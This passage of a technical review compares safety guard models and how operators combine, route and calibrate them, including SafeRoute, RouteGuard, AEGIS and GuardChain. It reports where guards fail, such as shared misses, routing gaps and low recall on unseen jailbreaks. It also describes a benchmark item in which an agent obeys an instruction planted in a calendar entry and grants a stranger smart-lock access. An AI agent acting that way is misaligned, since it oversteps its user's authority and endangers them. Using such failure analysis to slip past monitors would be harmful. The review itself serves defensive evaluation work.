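where κ grows with the proportion of bad items and with the harm done by accepting one. If 1% of a chatbot's inputs were harmful and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, κ would be about 1. Li and Hai tried values from 0.25 to 4. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose a rule for each group, and measured the loss on the other half.

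| How the number of votes was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from considering the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Measuring the correlations added a smaller improvement and changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases. For an operator with limited time, estimating the relative harm probably comes first.

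The correlation between two voters could also differ between good and bad items. This matters a great deal for guards, because the overlap on harmful inputs decides how many extra catches the "any" rule brings, while the overlap on harmless inputs decides how many extra false alarms it brings. Mixing the two cases from the earlier example shows the effect in a million inputs, 1% of them harmful:

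| Overlap on harmful inputs | Overlap on harmless inputs | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (case 2) | High (case 1) | 2,000 | 12,375 | 6 |
| Low (case 2) | Low (case 2) | 2,000 | 49,500 | 25 |
| High (case 1) | Low (case 2) | 500 | 49,500 | 99 |

The guards have the same recall and false-alarm rate in every row. Under the "any" rule, a guard's ideal partner misses different harmful inputs but raises the same false alarms. A single agreement figure such as kappa can't identify such a partner.

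Running the same model again is a poor substitute for adding a second model. Li and Hai found that repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and that taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the loss. The correlation between open models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated runs can steady a judge whose verdicts vary a lot from run to run, but they mostly repeat its mistakes.

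### Tests with real guards

Few studies have applied these rules to named guards and counted the harmful inputs that the combination caught. *Online Shift Detection* reports one of the closest tests, which used classifiers to detect changes in a system's traffic. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes. Adding Llama Guard under the "any" rule raised this to 48, and a third classifier added nothing. The thresholds weren't adjusted to hold the combined false-alarm rate steady, so even this small gain may be partly due to a more sensitive setting.

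Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, compared Llama Guard 3 with majority votes by small general-purpose models. They collected answers to 5,000 prompts from five chat models, then had every possible trio from a pool of six judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. They also tried three copies of one judge, a Llama model. Each cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate:

| Model that wrote the answers | Three different judges (median of 20 trios) | Three copies of one judge | Llama Guard 3 |
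|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6%, 3.5% | 49.6%, 5.4% | 31.6%, 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4%, 4.7% | 51.4%, 6.4% | 26.7%, 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6%, 2.9% | 30.6%, 3.2% | 23.2%, 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5%, 10.8% | 37.9%, 4.8% | 36.0%, 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2%, 12.9% | 36.6%, 4.8% | 13.2%, 0.6% |

The mixed trios had fewer false alarms than the three copies on the first three models but also caught less harm. On the two Qwen models, they caught more harm but had more false alarms. The typical mixed trio had a lower F1 than the three copies on three of the five models. These results are weak support for the idea that variety alone improves a vote.

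The typical mixed trio beat Llama Guard on F1 for four of the five models. But the correct labels came from a larger Qwen model that used the same short prompt as the judges, while Llama Guard applied its own taxonomy. This gave the judges an advantage they might not have under an operator's different rules.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), of Singapore's government technology agency, tried weighted scores instead of votes in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. Their data had 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks. They searched for the weights and threshold that gave the highest F1. Some pairs of models did modestly better than a single model, but performance often fell as they added more.

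Some older results also put limits on what a combination could do, although the researchers never built one. In the Palo Alto Networks test of three cloud platforms, Platform 2 missed 11 attacks. Adding Platform 3 under the "any" rule would have caught between 2 and 11 more attacks and blocked at least 125 more harmless prompts. Adding Platform 1 would have caught up to 11 more attacks and blocked one more harmless prompt. Platform 1 might therefore have been the better addition, even though it was the weaker guard by itself, catching only 65 attacks.

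The choice of rule can also change what an ensemble can detect, because guards cover different categories of harm. In the therapy study, the "any" rule would flag at least the 28% of the material that Llama Guard flagged. A majority vote would flag at most 3%, because it would also need a flag from OpenAI Moderation or ShieldGemma, and neither has a category for specialised advice. An operator who wants to block such advice should use Llama Guard's result alone for that category and hold votes only on harms that several guards cover.

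### AEGIS, an early ensemble of guards

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ensemble that learns which of its guards to trust. The NVIDIA researchers used two versions of Llama Guard and one of NeMo 43B, a general-purpose NVIDIA model, and trained all three on 11,000 examples that people had labelled for the project. One version of Llama Guard learned to treat examples labelled "needs caution" as unsafe, and the other learned to treat them as safe.

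AEGIS doesn't take a vote. Every guard starts with a weight of 1. For each input, the algorithm picks one guard at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and uses its verdict. It then receives feedback on the correct answer and updates every guard's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss measures how far the guard's verdict was from the feedback, and η sets how fast the weights change. Ghosh and colleagues set η to 0.05 in one version. With that value, if each error counts as a loss of 1, a guard that has made 20 more errors than another has about 37% of the other's weight, and one that has made 100 more has less than 1%.

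This method has a mathematical guarantee that, after T inputs with K guards, its expected total loss exceeds the best guard's by at most an amount proportional to √(T log K). The bound on the average gap per input therefore halves each time the number of inputs quadruples. The method isn't guaranteed to do better than the best guard. Because the weights don't depend on the text, the algorithm learns which guard is best overall, but not which is best for a particular kind of input.

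Ghosh and colleagues tested the combined guards by feeding in OpenAI's moderation dataset one prompt at a time. Performance approached that of the best single guard, as the theory predicts. The feedback came from GPT-4 instead of the dataset's human labels, so "best" meant the guard that agreed most with GPT-4. The researchers intended a company's own safety staff to give the feedback in real use.

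The clearest improvements came from training the individual guards. These are their F1 scores:

| Guard | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat | AEGIS test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard, "needs caution" as unsafe | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, "needs caution" as safe | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Original NeMo 43B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| NeMo 43B after training | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

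The stricter Llama Guard did better than the looser one on AEGIS's own test set and worse on the other two. An algorithm that learns from feedback could help an operator who doesn't know in advance which version fits the product's policy.

NVIDIA's later guards were trained on much more data. *Opir* (2026) describes the successor, Aegis 2.0, as a larger dataset with a refined taxonomy, plus a set of 8-billion-parameter guards. *TRACE* (2026) lists NVIDIA's 2025 guard as a single model trained on 514,617 examples, about 47 times as many as each AEGIS guard.

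### What extra guards cost

Running guards in parallel makes the user wait for the slowest one, and running them in sequence adds their delays together. Le and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per check for Prompt Guard, 0.53 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 1.00 for the smallest Qwen3Guard, so running all three would take about 1.00 second in parallel and 1.57 in sequence. Adding guards also makes occasional delays more common. If each of three guards is slow on 1% of calls, and the slow calls are unrelated, about 3% of requests are delayed.

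When guards run in parallel, the operator pays for every call. Running them in sequence can save money, but how much depends on the rule. In the example with a million inputs, guard A flags about 69,000. Under the "all" rule, guard B needs to check only those, since an input that A passes will pass anyway. The operator then pays for about 7% more calls than with A alone. Under the "any" rule, B has to check the other 931,000, which adds about 93%.

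Ghosh and colleagues proposed another way to save money. AEGIS would run all its guards only during short learning periods and use the best one alone between them. This would cost less, but the operator would have just one guard's protection during those longer stretches.

### Disagreement as a reason for human review

The number of guards that vote "harmful" gives information that a single verdict leaves out. Chen and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers rose with each additional "harmful" vote, most sharply between one vote and two. They suggest logging an answer after one vote, sending it for closer review after two, and applying the strictest response after three.

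Guards A and B show how this might work in practice. In case 2, with a million inputs of which 1% are harmful, the verdicts divide the traffic as follows:

| Verdicts | Inputs | Harmful inputs | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 17,875 | 5,500 | 31% |
| Only one flags | 103,000 | 4,000 | 3.9% |
| Neither flags | 879,125 | 500 | 0.06% |

If the operator blocks whatever both guards flag and sends the disagreements to people who always decide correctly, the system has the 95% recall of the "any" rule and the 1.25% false-alarm rate of the "all" rule. But reviewing the 103,000 disputed items at 30 seconds each would take more than 850 hours, and 96% of the items would be harmless.

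In case 1 the queue is much shorter, with 25,750 inputs, but 2,000 harmful inputs get past both guards and never reach a reviewer. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that the guards share. Li and Hai show that even unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared mistake if voters' errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. An operator could look for shared mistakes by having people check a random sample of the inputs that every guard passed.

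If reviewers' time is limited, it may be better to start with inputs that both guards flag than with those that only one flags. In the table, inputs flagged by both are about eight times as likely to be harmful, though most are still false alarms. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes how Meta instead ranked posts for human review using a single score that combined many risk models and gave the more reliable ones more influence.

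The case for review is stronger where guards are poor at automatic blocking. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several prompt-injection detectors on a deliberately mixed benchmark. At thresholds that allowed only 1% false alarms, none caught more than 12.5% of the attacks.

A review queue protects users only if someone reads it in time. One of the judges in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Each group of three judges that included this one let through 5 dangerous actions if those answers count as catches, and 19 to 25 if they count as misses.

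## Does choosing a guard for each input improve safety?

Instead of running an ensemble on every input, an operator can use a router to choose which guard or guards judge each one. Some routers choose by difficulty, mainly to save time and money. They send most inputs to a small guard and the hard ones to a large guard. Others aim to improve the verdicts by choosing according to the type of harm, sending a suspected cyberattack to one specialist guard and hate speech to another.

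### A small guard first, a large one for hard inputs

The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose fast first stage rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to slower stages.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a simple formula for the accuracy of such a system:

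accuracy = A + e × Δ

A is the accuracy of the small guard alone, and e is the share of inputs sent to the large guard. Δ is the large guard's accuracy minus the small guard's on those inputs. Sending an input to the large guard helps only if it is more likely than the small guard to classify that input correctly.

Many systems send an input to a larger model when the small model's confidence in its answer is low. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), this works best when the large model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. It can fail when the large model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs, when the training labels contain many errors, or when real inputs differ from the training data. A guard with a different taxonomy is a kind of specialist, so the small guard's confidence may not predict well when that guard would help.

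### How SafeRoute learns which inputs are hard

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a router to predict when a larger guard would help. The small guard was the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and the larger one was the 8-billion-parameter version of either Llama Guard 3 or IBM's Granite Guardian.

They ran both guards on the training part of WildGuardMix, the collection behind WildGuard, and compared the verdicts with the correct answers. Each example then got a label for the router to learn:

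| Small guard | Large guard | Router should |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the small guard's verdict |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the small guard's verdict |
| Wrong | Right | Use the large guard |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keep the small guard's verdict |

Few examples belong in the third row, so the researchers balanced the two labels in each training batch. They also added seven paraphrases per example to give the router more varied training data.

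The router adds little work because its input is a list of numbers that the small guard has to compute anyway. A guard model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Llama Guard computes its verdict from the list that its last layer produces for the end of the text. SafeRoute feeds the same list into a three-layer neural network, which computes a score. If the score is above a threshold, the large guard judges the input.

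Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much routing mistakes can cost:

R(router) ≤ R(perfect router) + M × √P(wrong choice)

R is the average loss, which is larger when a guard gives the correct answer a low probability. P(wrong choice) is the share of inputs on which the router's choice differs from the label in the table, and M measures the typical gap between the two guards' losses. The proof starts by noting that the two routers' losses can differ only on inputs where they choose different guards. Because of the square root, cutting the share of wrong choices from 4% to 1% only halves the last term, from 0.2M to 0.1M.

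The bound equals the perfect router's loss if the real router makes no mistakes, but it doesn't show that such a router is possible. SafeRoute uses only the small guard's numbers, which may not be enough to predict what the large guard would get right. Adding numbers from the large guard improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large guard on every input.

### How close did it get to a perfect router?

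The WildGuardMix test of prompts with responses has 282 harmful and 1,407 harmless items. The table gives each system's errors, calculated from the reported precision and recall. The SafeRoute figures are rounded averages over five training runs.

| System | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama Guard | 95 | 89 | 0.670 |
| Large Llama Guard | 107 | 37 | 0.709 |
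| SafeRoute | 100 | 34 | 0.731 |
| Perfect router | 73 | 22 | 0.815 |

The perfect router used the large guard on only 89 items (5.27%), where it corrected 22 of the small guard's misses and 67 of its false alarms. It also beat the large guard, because it kept the small guard's verdict on 49 items that only the small guard got right. The two guards gave the same verdict on the other 1,551 items, so routing affected only the amount of computation there. No operator can build this router, since it needs the correct answer to every item in advance.

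SafeRoute did better than either guard alone, but only because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed about five more harmful items than the small guard. The pattern was similar when results were averaged across all six test sets. Precision rose from 0.65 with the small guard to 0.78 with SafeRoute, while recall rose only from 0.73 to 0.74.

In identifying the items that only the large guard got right, the router had an average F1 of about 0.50, compared with about 0.35 for a simpler rule based on uncertainty. That rule used the large guard whenever the small guard put the probability of harm between roughly 11% and 89%. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.50 would mean that half of the inputs sent to the large guard didn't need it, and half of those that needed it stayed with the small guard.

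These are the F1 scores for the final verdicts:

| Test set | Small guard | Large guard | Uncertainty rule | SafeRoute | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| WildGuardMix, with responses | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.815 |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.614 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.858 |
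| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.884 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.824 |

On average, SafeRoute performed about as well as the large guard and took roughly half the time. It processed ToxicChat in 75 seconds, compared with 149 for the large guard and 94 for the uncertainty rule. An operator who can't run the large guard on every input would gain a lot from SafeRoute. If the operator already runs the large guard on everything, switching would save time but add little safety.

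SafeRoute beat the large guard by about 0.02 on the two WildGuardMix tests, which come from the same collection as its training data, but was slightly worse on average on the other four sets. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found a stronger version of this pattern in routers that choose which chatbot should answer a request. When the training and test requests came from the same categories of harm, their router produced less harm on average than the best single chatbot. When they held whole categories out of training, the router mostly stopped varying its choice by request. In 91% of cases with two chatbots available, it matched a policy of always using the one that did better in training. A router that chooses between guards could have the same weakness when users bring new kinds of requests.

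### The error in SafeRoute's input format

The SafeRoute results above come from a revised version of the paper, published in December 2026. The researchers had found two errors in how they prepared text for the small guard, so they fixed them and reran every experiment.

When a batch mixed lone prompts with prompts that had responses, the researchers' code gave each lone prompt the word "None" as its response. The template then had the guard judge that response instead of the prompt. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, the guard would have judged whether "None" was harmful.

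About 70% of the training examples were lone prompts. For these, both the router's input numbers and its training labels came from verdicts on the wrong input, "None". The code formatted lone prompts correctly in the tests, so the router was tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The code also began each text with two start markers instead of the one in the official format. Fixing this lowered the small guard's average F1 from 0.680 to 0.672, with most of the change on ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset.

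The main conclusions held after the corrections. SafeRoute was still better than the uncertainty-based methods at finding hard items on all six test sets, with both large guards. But one finding changed. Numbers from two earlier layers of the small guard were better than the last layer's for finding hard items, although they led to worse final verdicts. The two measures can rank the layers differently because using the large guard needlessly counts as a routing error even if it doesn't change the verdict.

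A wrapper in a common interface could make the same mistake by filling an empty response field with "None". The guard would still return a normal-looking verdict, so the developer would get no warning.

### Specialists for different harms

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests routing inputs to guards by type of harm. The paper argues that a single guard has trouble learning very different rules at once. For instance, an AI agent that deletes someone's emails without permission breaks a safety rule for agents but may not fit any ordinary definition of harmful content.

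They first built a benchmark, GuardZoo, from nine existing datasets. Its 32,460 items include single prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions, and about half are unsafe. The 15 categories of harm include hate speech, self-harm, copyright violations and agent safety. More than a third of the unsafe items belong to several categories, and a guard has to name all of them to get full marks.

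Three models from different vendors labelled every item: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If all three agreed on the verdict and the exact categories, their answer became the label. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 items (38%). A difference over one category was enough to send an item to the annotators, so 38% is not the rate at which the models disagreed about safety.

Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but 62% of its labels come from three models that agreed. If all three made the same mistake, it was recorded as the correct answer. This matters less for comparing two guards trained on the same labels than for judging how safe either would be in use.

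The researchers then built RouteGuard, which has a router and five specialist guards, or experts. Each expert is a copy of the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on one group of harms:

| Expert | Harms it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent | Unsafe actions by AI agents |
| Cyber | Cyberattacks, copyright violations, sensitive information about organisations and governments |
| Physical harm | Violence, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, abuse of children or animals |
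| Non-violent misconduct | Other unethical behaviour |
| Social | Hate, sexual content, misinformation, controversial topics |

The Harm and Social groups are broad, and in the published list no expert is assigned terrorism and organised crime, which is one of the 15 categories.

The router is a larger Qwen3Guard trained to write a list of experts, such as `{agent, cyber}`. For an input it classifies as safe, it writes an empty list, called the null route, and no expert sees the input. Each chosen expert lists the harms it finds in its own group, or returns "none". RouteGuard takes the union of these lists, and if the union is empty, the verdict is safe.

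In one GuardZoo item, a user asks an AI agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give a guest permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The correct categories are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, so the router should choose three experts, each of which should contribute one category to the result.

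### Did the specialists do better?

The researchers compared RouteGuard with single guards, both as released and after training on GuardZoo. The table covers the versions with 8 or 9 billion parameters and RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router. Scores are F1 in per cent. The category score, calculated only on unsafe items, is the average F1 across the 15 categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

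| Guard | Safe or unsafe | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 69.87 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3Guard, as released | 80.23 | 26.63 |
| ShieldGemma, as released | 75.61 | 40.79 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on GuardZoo | 90.46 | 68.80 |
| Qwen3Guard, trained on GuardZoo | 91.26 | 70.54 |
| ShieldGemma, trained on GuardZoo | 90.88 | 69.66 |
| RouteGuard | 91.48 | 70.99 |

The released guards were much worse at naming the category than at separating safe from unsafe, probably mostly because GuardZoo's taxonomy differs from their own. After training on the same data, guards from three vendors scored within two points of one another.

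RouteGuard beat the best single guard by only 0.45 points on categories and 0.22 on telling safe from unsafe. A change of seven points in one of the 15 categories would erase the lead on categories. Routing helped more on categories when the router was small. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored 67.76 on categories, compared with 62.65 for a single Qwen3Guard of that size. It was slightly worse than that guard at telling safe from unsafe.

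The specialists did learn something useful. On its own group of harms, the small agent expert scored 94, compared with 83 for a single 8-billion-parameter guard. The small social expert scored 71, below the single guard's 74.

A harder test used ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the researchers had kept out of training. The last column pools all categories, so common ones count for more.

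| Guard | Safe or unsafe | Categories, equal weight | Categories, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, trained on GuardZoo | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| ShieldGemma, trained on GuardZoo | 65.64 | 24.52 | 44.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on GuardZoo | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

On unfamiliar sources, RouteGuard's lead over the best single guard grew to 1.4 points with equal weights and 6.6 points on the pooled score. But it was barely better than Llama Guard for an application that only blocks or allows text, and all the category scores were far lower than on familiar sources.

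Qwen3Guard was the best single guard on familiar data but the worst of the three on new sources. RouteGuard, built from the same model family, avoided that drop, which is the best evidence here that specialists can help. But an operator could have got nearly the same protection by choosing Llama Guard.

Mo and colleagues also suggest that specialists make it easier to cover new threats. They added experts one at a time, left the old ones unchanged, and retrained the router on a fifth of the data from all the groups so far. RouteGuard maintained its category scores better than single guards trained on each new group in turn. However, the comparison favours RouteGuard because its router was retrained on old examples.

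### An input sent to the wrong guard, or to none

A router adds a new way for the system to fail. In the smart lock example, an empty list from the router would let the agent's action through, however good the experts were. The action would also go through if the router chose only the social expert, because that expert was trained to return "none" for harms outside its group. If the router chose only the agent expert, the system could still block the action, but the record would leave out the cyberattack.

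RouteGuard catches a harmful input only if the router sends it to a suitable expert and that expert flags it. If the router sends 95% of harmful inputs to a suitable expert, and the experts catch 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. A false alarm takes two mistakes, because an expert can still clear a harmless input that the router wrongly sends it. The design therefore favours fewer false alarms over fewer misses.

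The researchers tried four other routers with the same experts, which gives some idea of how much routing errors can lower scores. The weakest, which chose experts by looking up similar training examples, scored 71 for telling safe from unsafe and 49 for identifying categories, compared with 91 and 71 for RouteGuard. The other three scored 80 to 82 and 58 to 59, respectively. All four did worse than a single guard trained on the same data.

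Routers that rely on confidence fail worst when a lightweight guard gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardChain, a jailbreak detector. It checks a prompt against fixed patterns, then passes it to a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies. If that classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65, a stronger neural network decides. Otherwise the lightweight classifier's verdict stands.

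GuardChain was tested on 3,196 attacks from sources it hadn't seen in training. The cheap classifier labelled 2,307 of them (72%) harmless. The paper says the classifier was confident enough about all of these to skip the stronger network, but it also says the network caught 397 of them. About 1,910 attacks (60%) probably got through, which matches the reported F1 of 0.573.

The stronger network would have scored 0.981 if it had judged every prompt. That score overstates its ability, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks and a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.985. The stronger network's recall of 97.5% is still far above GuardChain's. GuardChain cost about half as much to run but took 43 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 24 for the stronger network alone.

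Even on familiar attacks, GuardChain had an F1 of 0.911, below both the lightweight classifier (0.968) and the stronger network (0.960). The pattern check seems to be responsible, since adding it to the lightweight classifier alone lowered that classifier's F1 to 0.909. On new attacks, Majhi and colleagues raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 by widening the range of scores that counted as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, which sent more prompts to the stronger network. Attacks that the lightweight classifier scores near zero still don't reach that network.

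An operator with small specialists could avoid routing errors by running all of them on every input and combining their verdicts. RouteGuard's five specialists have 3 billion parameters in total, while its router has 8 billion, so this might even take less compute than routing. It could also raise more false alarms if a single flag were enough to block an input. The paper's main comparison doesn't include this option.

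### Would routing work with guards from different vendors?

The best evidence comes from SafeRoute's pairing of Meta's small Llama Guard with IBM's Granite Guardian. On the WildGuardMix prompts, 754 of which were harmful and 945 harmless, the reported scores imply these approximate counts:

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama Guard | 520 | 111 |
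| Granite Guardian | 695 | 214 |
| SafeRoute | 656 | 116 |

Here routing clearly improved safety over using the small guard alone. It caught most of the harmful inputs that Granite Guardian caught and the small guard missed, and it avoided about half of Granite Guardian's false alarms.

HarmBench gives some evidence that pairing guards from different vendors can help even when the second guard is weaker. Granite Guardian had a lower F1 there than the large Llama Guard, 0.814 against 0.846. But a perfect router would have reached 0.913 with Granite Guardian and 0.884 with the large Llama Guard, so Granite Guardian's verdicts complemented the small guard's better. The real router still did worse with Granite Guardian, scoring 0.835 against 0.850 with the large Llama Guard.

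A SafeRoute-style router would also be harder to swap than the guards. It takes the small guard's internal activations as input, so that guard has to be a downloadable model, and the router wouldn't work with a different one. The large guard could be a moderation service, because the router's training labels require only its verdicts. But if the developer replaced the large guard, or its vendor updated it, the old labels would no longer show which inputs it helps with. A common interface would let the developer switch guards by changing a name in the code, but the router would still choose as if the old guard were in place.

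RouteGuard is weaker evidence about vendors' guards, because its experts share a base model and were trained on one taxonomy. RouteGuard can combine the experts' lists because each category has the same definition for every expert. An operator who used Llama Guard for fraud and ShieldGemma for violence would have to match their categories and decide what to do when ShieldGemma flagged a text for something outside its assigned subject. The operator would also need a router that could recognise possible fraud. Neither study tested released guards in this arrangement.

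## What should be tested before one guard replaces another?

Two guards can be about equally accurate but make opposite mistakes, so an operator should compare false alarms and misses separately before a swap. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) did this for 13 models on the same items: four guard models, six open general-purpose models, and three reference models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

The items come from seven benchmarks, about 200 from each, half of them harmful. Four are XSTest, ToxiGen, and the datasets behind WildGuard and Aegis. The other three are BeaverTails, which contains prompts with answers; ToxiChat, which contains Reddit conversations (and is not ToxicChat); and Ethics, which contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions. The general-purpose models answered a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "don't flag". The guards used their own formats,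 and Hu left Ethics out of the guards' scores because content guards aren't meant to judge morality.

| Model | Type | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | General-purpose | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | General-purpose | 5.7% | 24.9% |
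| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis guard | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |

ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, which covers many harms outside ShieldGemma's four categories. The gaps in the table mean that replacing WildGuard with ShieldGemma would change at least 24% of the verdicts on these items. Hu published every model's verdict on every item, so anyone can calculate the exact percentage for a pair of guards.

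Hu concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 33%. Without Llama 3.1, the average for the other five models drops to about 23%, and the smaller Qwen model had a lower rate than the Aegis guard on the same benchmarks. WildGuard and the Aegis guard also had an advantage because part of the test resembled their training data.

The wording of the question mattered too. Hu swapped the two letters, so that (A) meant "don't flag", and retested four of the general-purpose models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, a model that had mostly raised false alarms now mostly missed harm, or the reverse. All four reversals came from OLMo and Gemma. On Ethics, for example, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, while its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Llama 3.1 still mostly raised false alarms, but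 its average false-alarm rate on the three benchmarks fell from 88% to 37%, so much of its 85% in the table may come from the format of the question.

Rewording the instruction without moving the letters reversed the direction in only one of the 12 combinations. Hu didn't try either change on the dedicated guards, which have fixed formats. But a developer who uses a general-purpose model as a guard should test it through the product's own wrapper, because the wrapper's prompt can affect error rates as much as the choice of model does.

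### What does a score of 0.99 mean?

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), for which researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

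Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b*, and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated guard has an ECE of 0. The general-purpose models in Hu's test averaged 94% confidence but were right only 74% of the time. Their ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for the four guards.

A low ECE doesn't make a good guard. OLMo had almost the lowest ECE of the six general-purpose models and the highest miss rate.

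Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of a guard's score by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a score:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ / T)), where ℓ = ln(score / (1 − score))

An operator finds the temperature T by trying values on labelled examples and keeping the one that makes the correct labels most probable. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The best T was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama 3.1, and the next table shows how each changes four scores.

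| Original score | With T = 2.7 | With T = 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Before scaling, a score of 0.99 from Llama 3.1 was much less reliable than the same score from OLMo. After scaling, equal scores from the two models should mean roughly equal chances of harm, so an application can compare them or apply one threshold to both. Scaling cut the general-purpose models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

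But no score crosses 0.5, so verdicts at that default threshold stay the same. Llama 3.1 would still flag 85% of the harmless items after scaling, though with less confidence. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. For example, a program that flags scores above 0.8 would flag an item with Llama 3.1's score of 0.99 before scaling and pass it afterwards. Scaling also preserves the order of the scores, so it can't help a guard that ranks harmless texts above harmful ones.

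### Does a correction carry over to new data?

In the first large study of guard calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on OpenAI's. On a set of jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

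Liu and colleagues then chose each guard's temperature using XSTest and applied it everywhere. On prompts, average ECE improved by at most 2.2 percentage points, and Llama Guard 3's didn't improve at all. On responses, MD-Judge's average ECE worsened from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu's much larger improvements came from fitting the temperature on half of the pooled items and testing it on the other half. An operator should therefore expect the largest improvement from a temperature fitted on the product's own traffic.

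Later studies found similar overconfidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found it in Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and found that temperature scaling reduced it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in its test, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of the guard it introduces. The paper also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, a useful number for an operator who plans to send only uncertain cases to human reviewers.

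Some guards produce scores that leave little room for recalibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that writes out its reasoning first with one that returns only a label. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. With false alarms capped at 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

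The share of harmful inputs matters as well. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm on a test set that is half harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of a product's traffic is harmful, and the harmful and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds become

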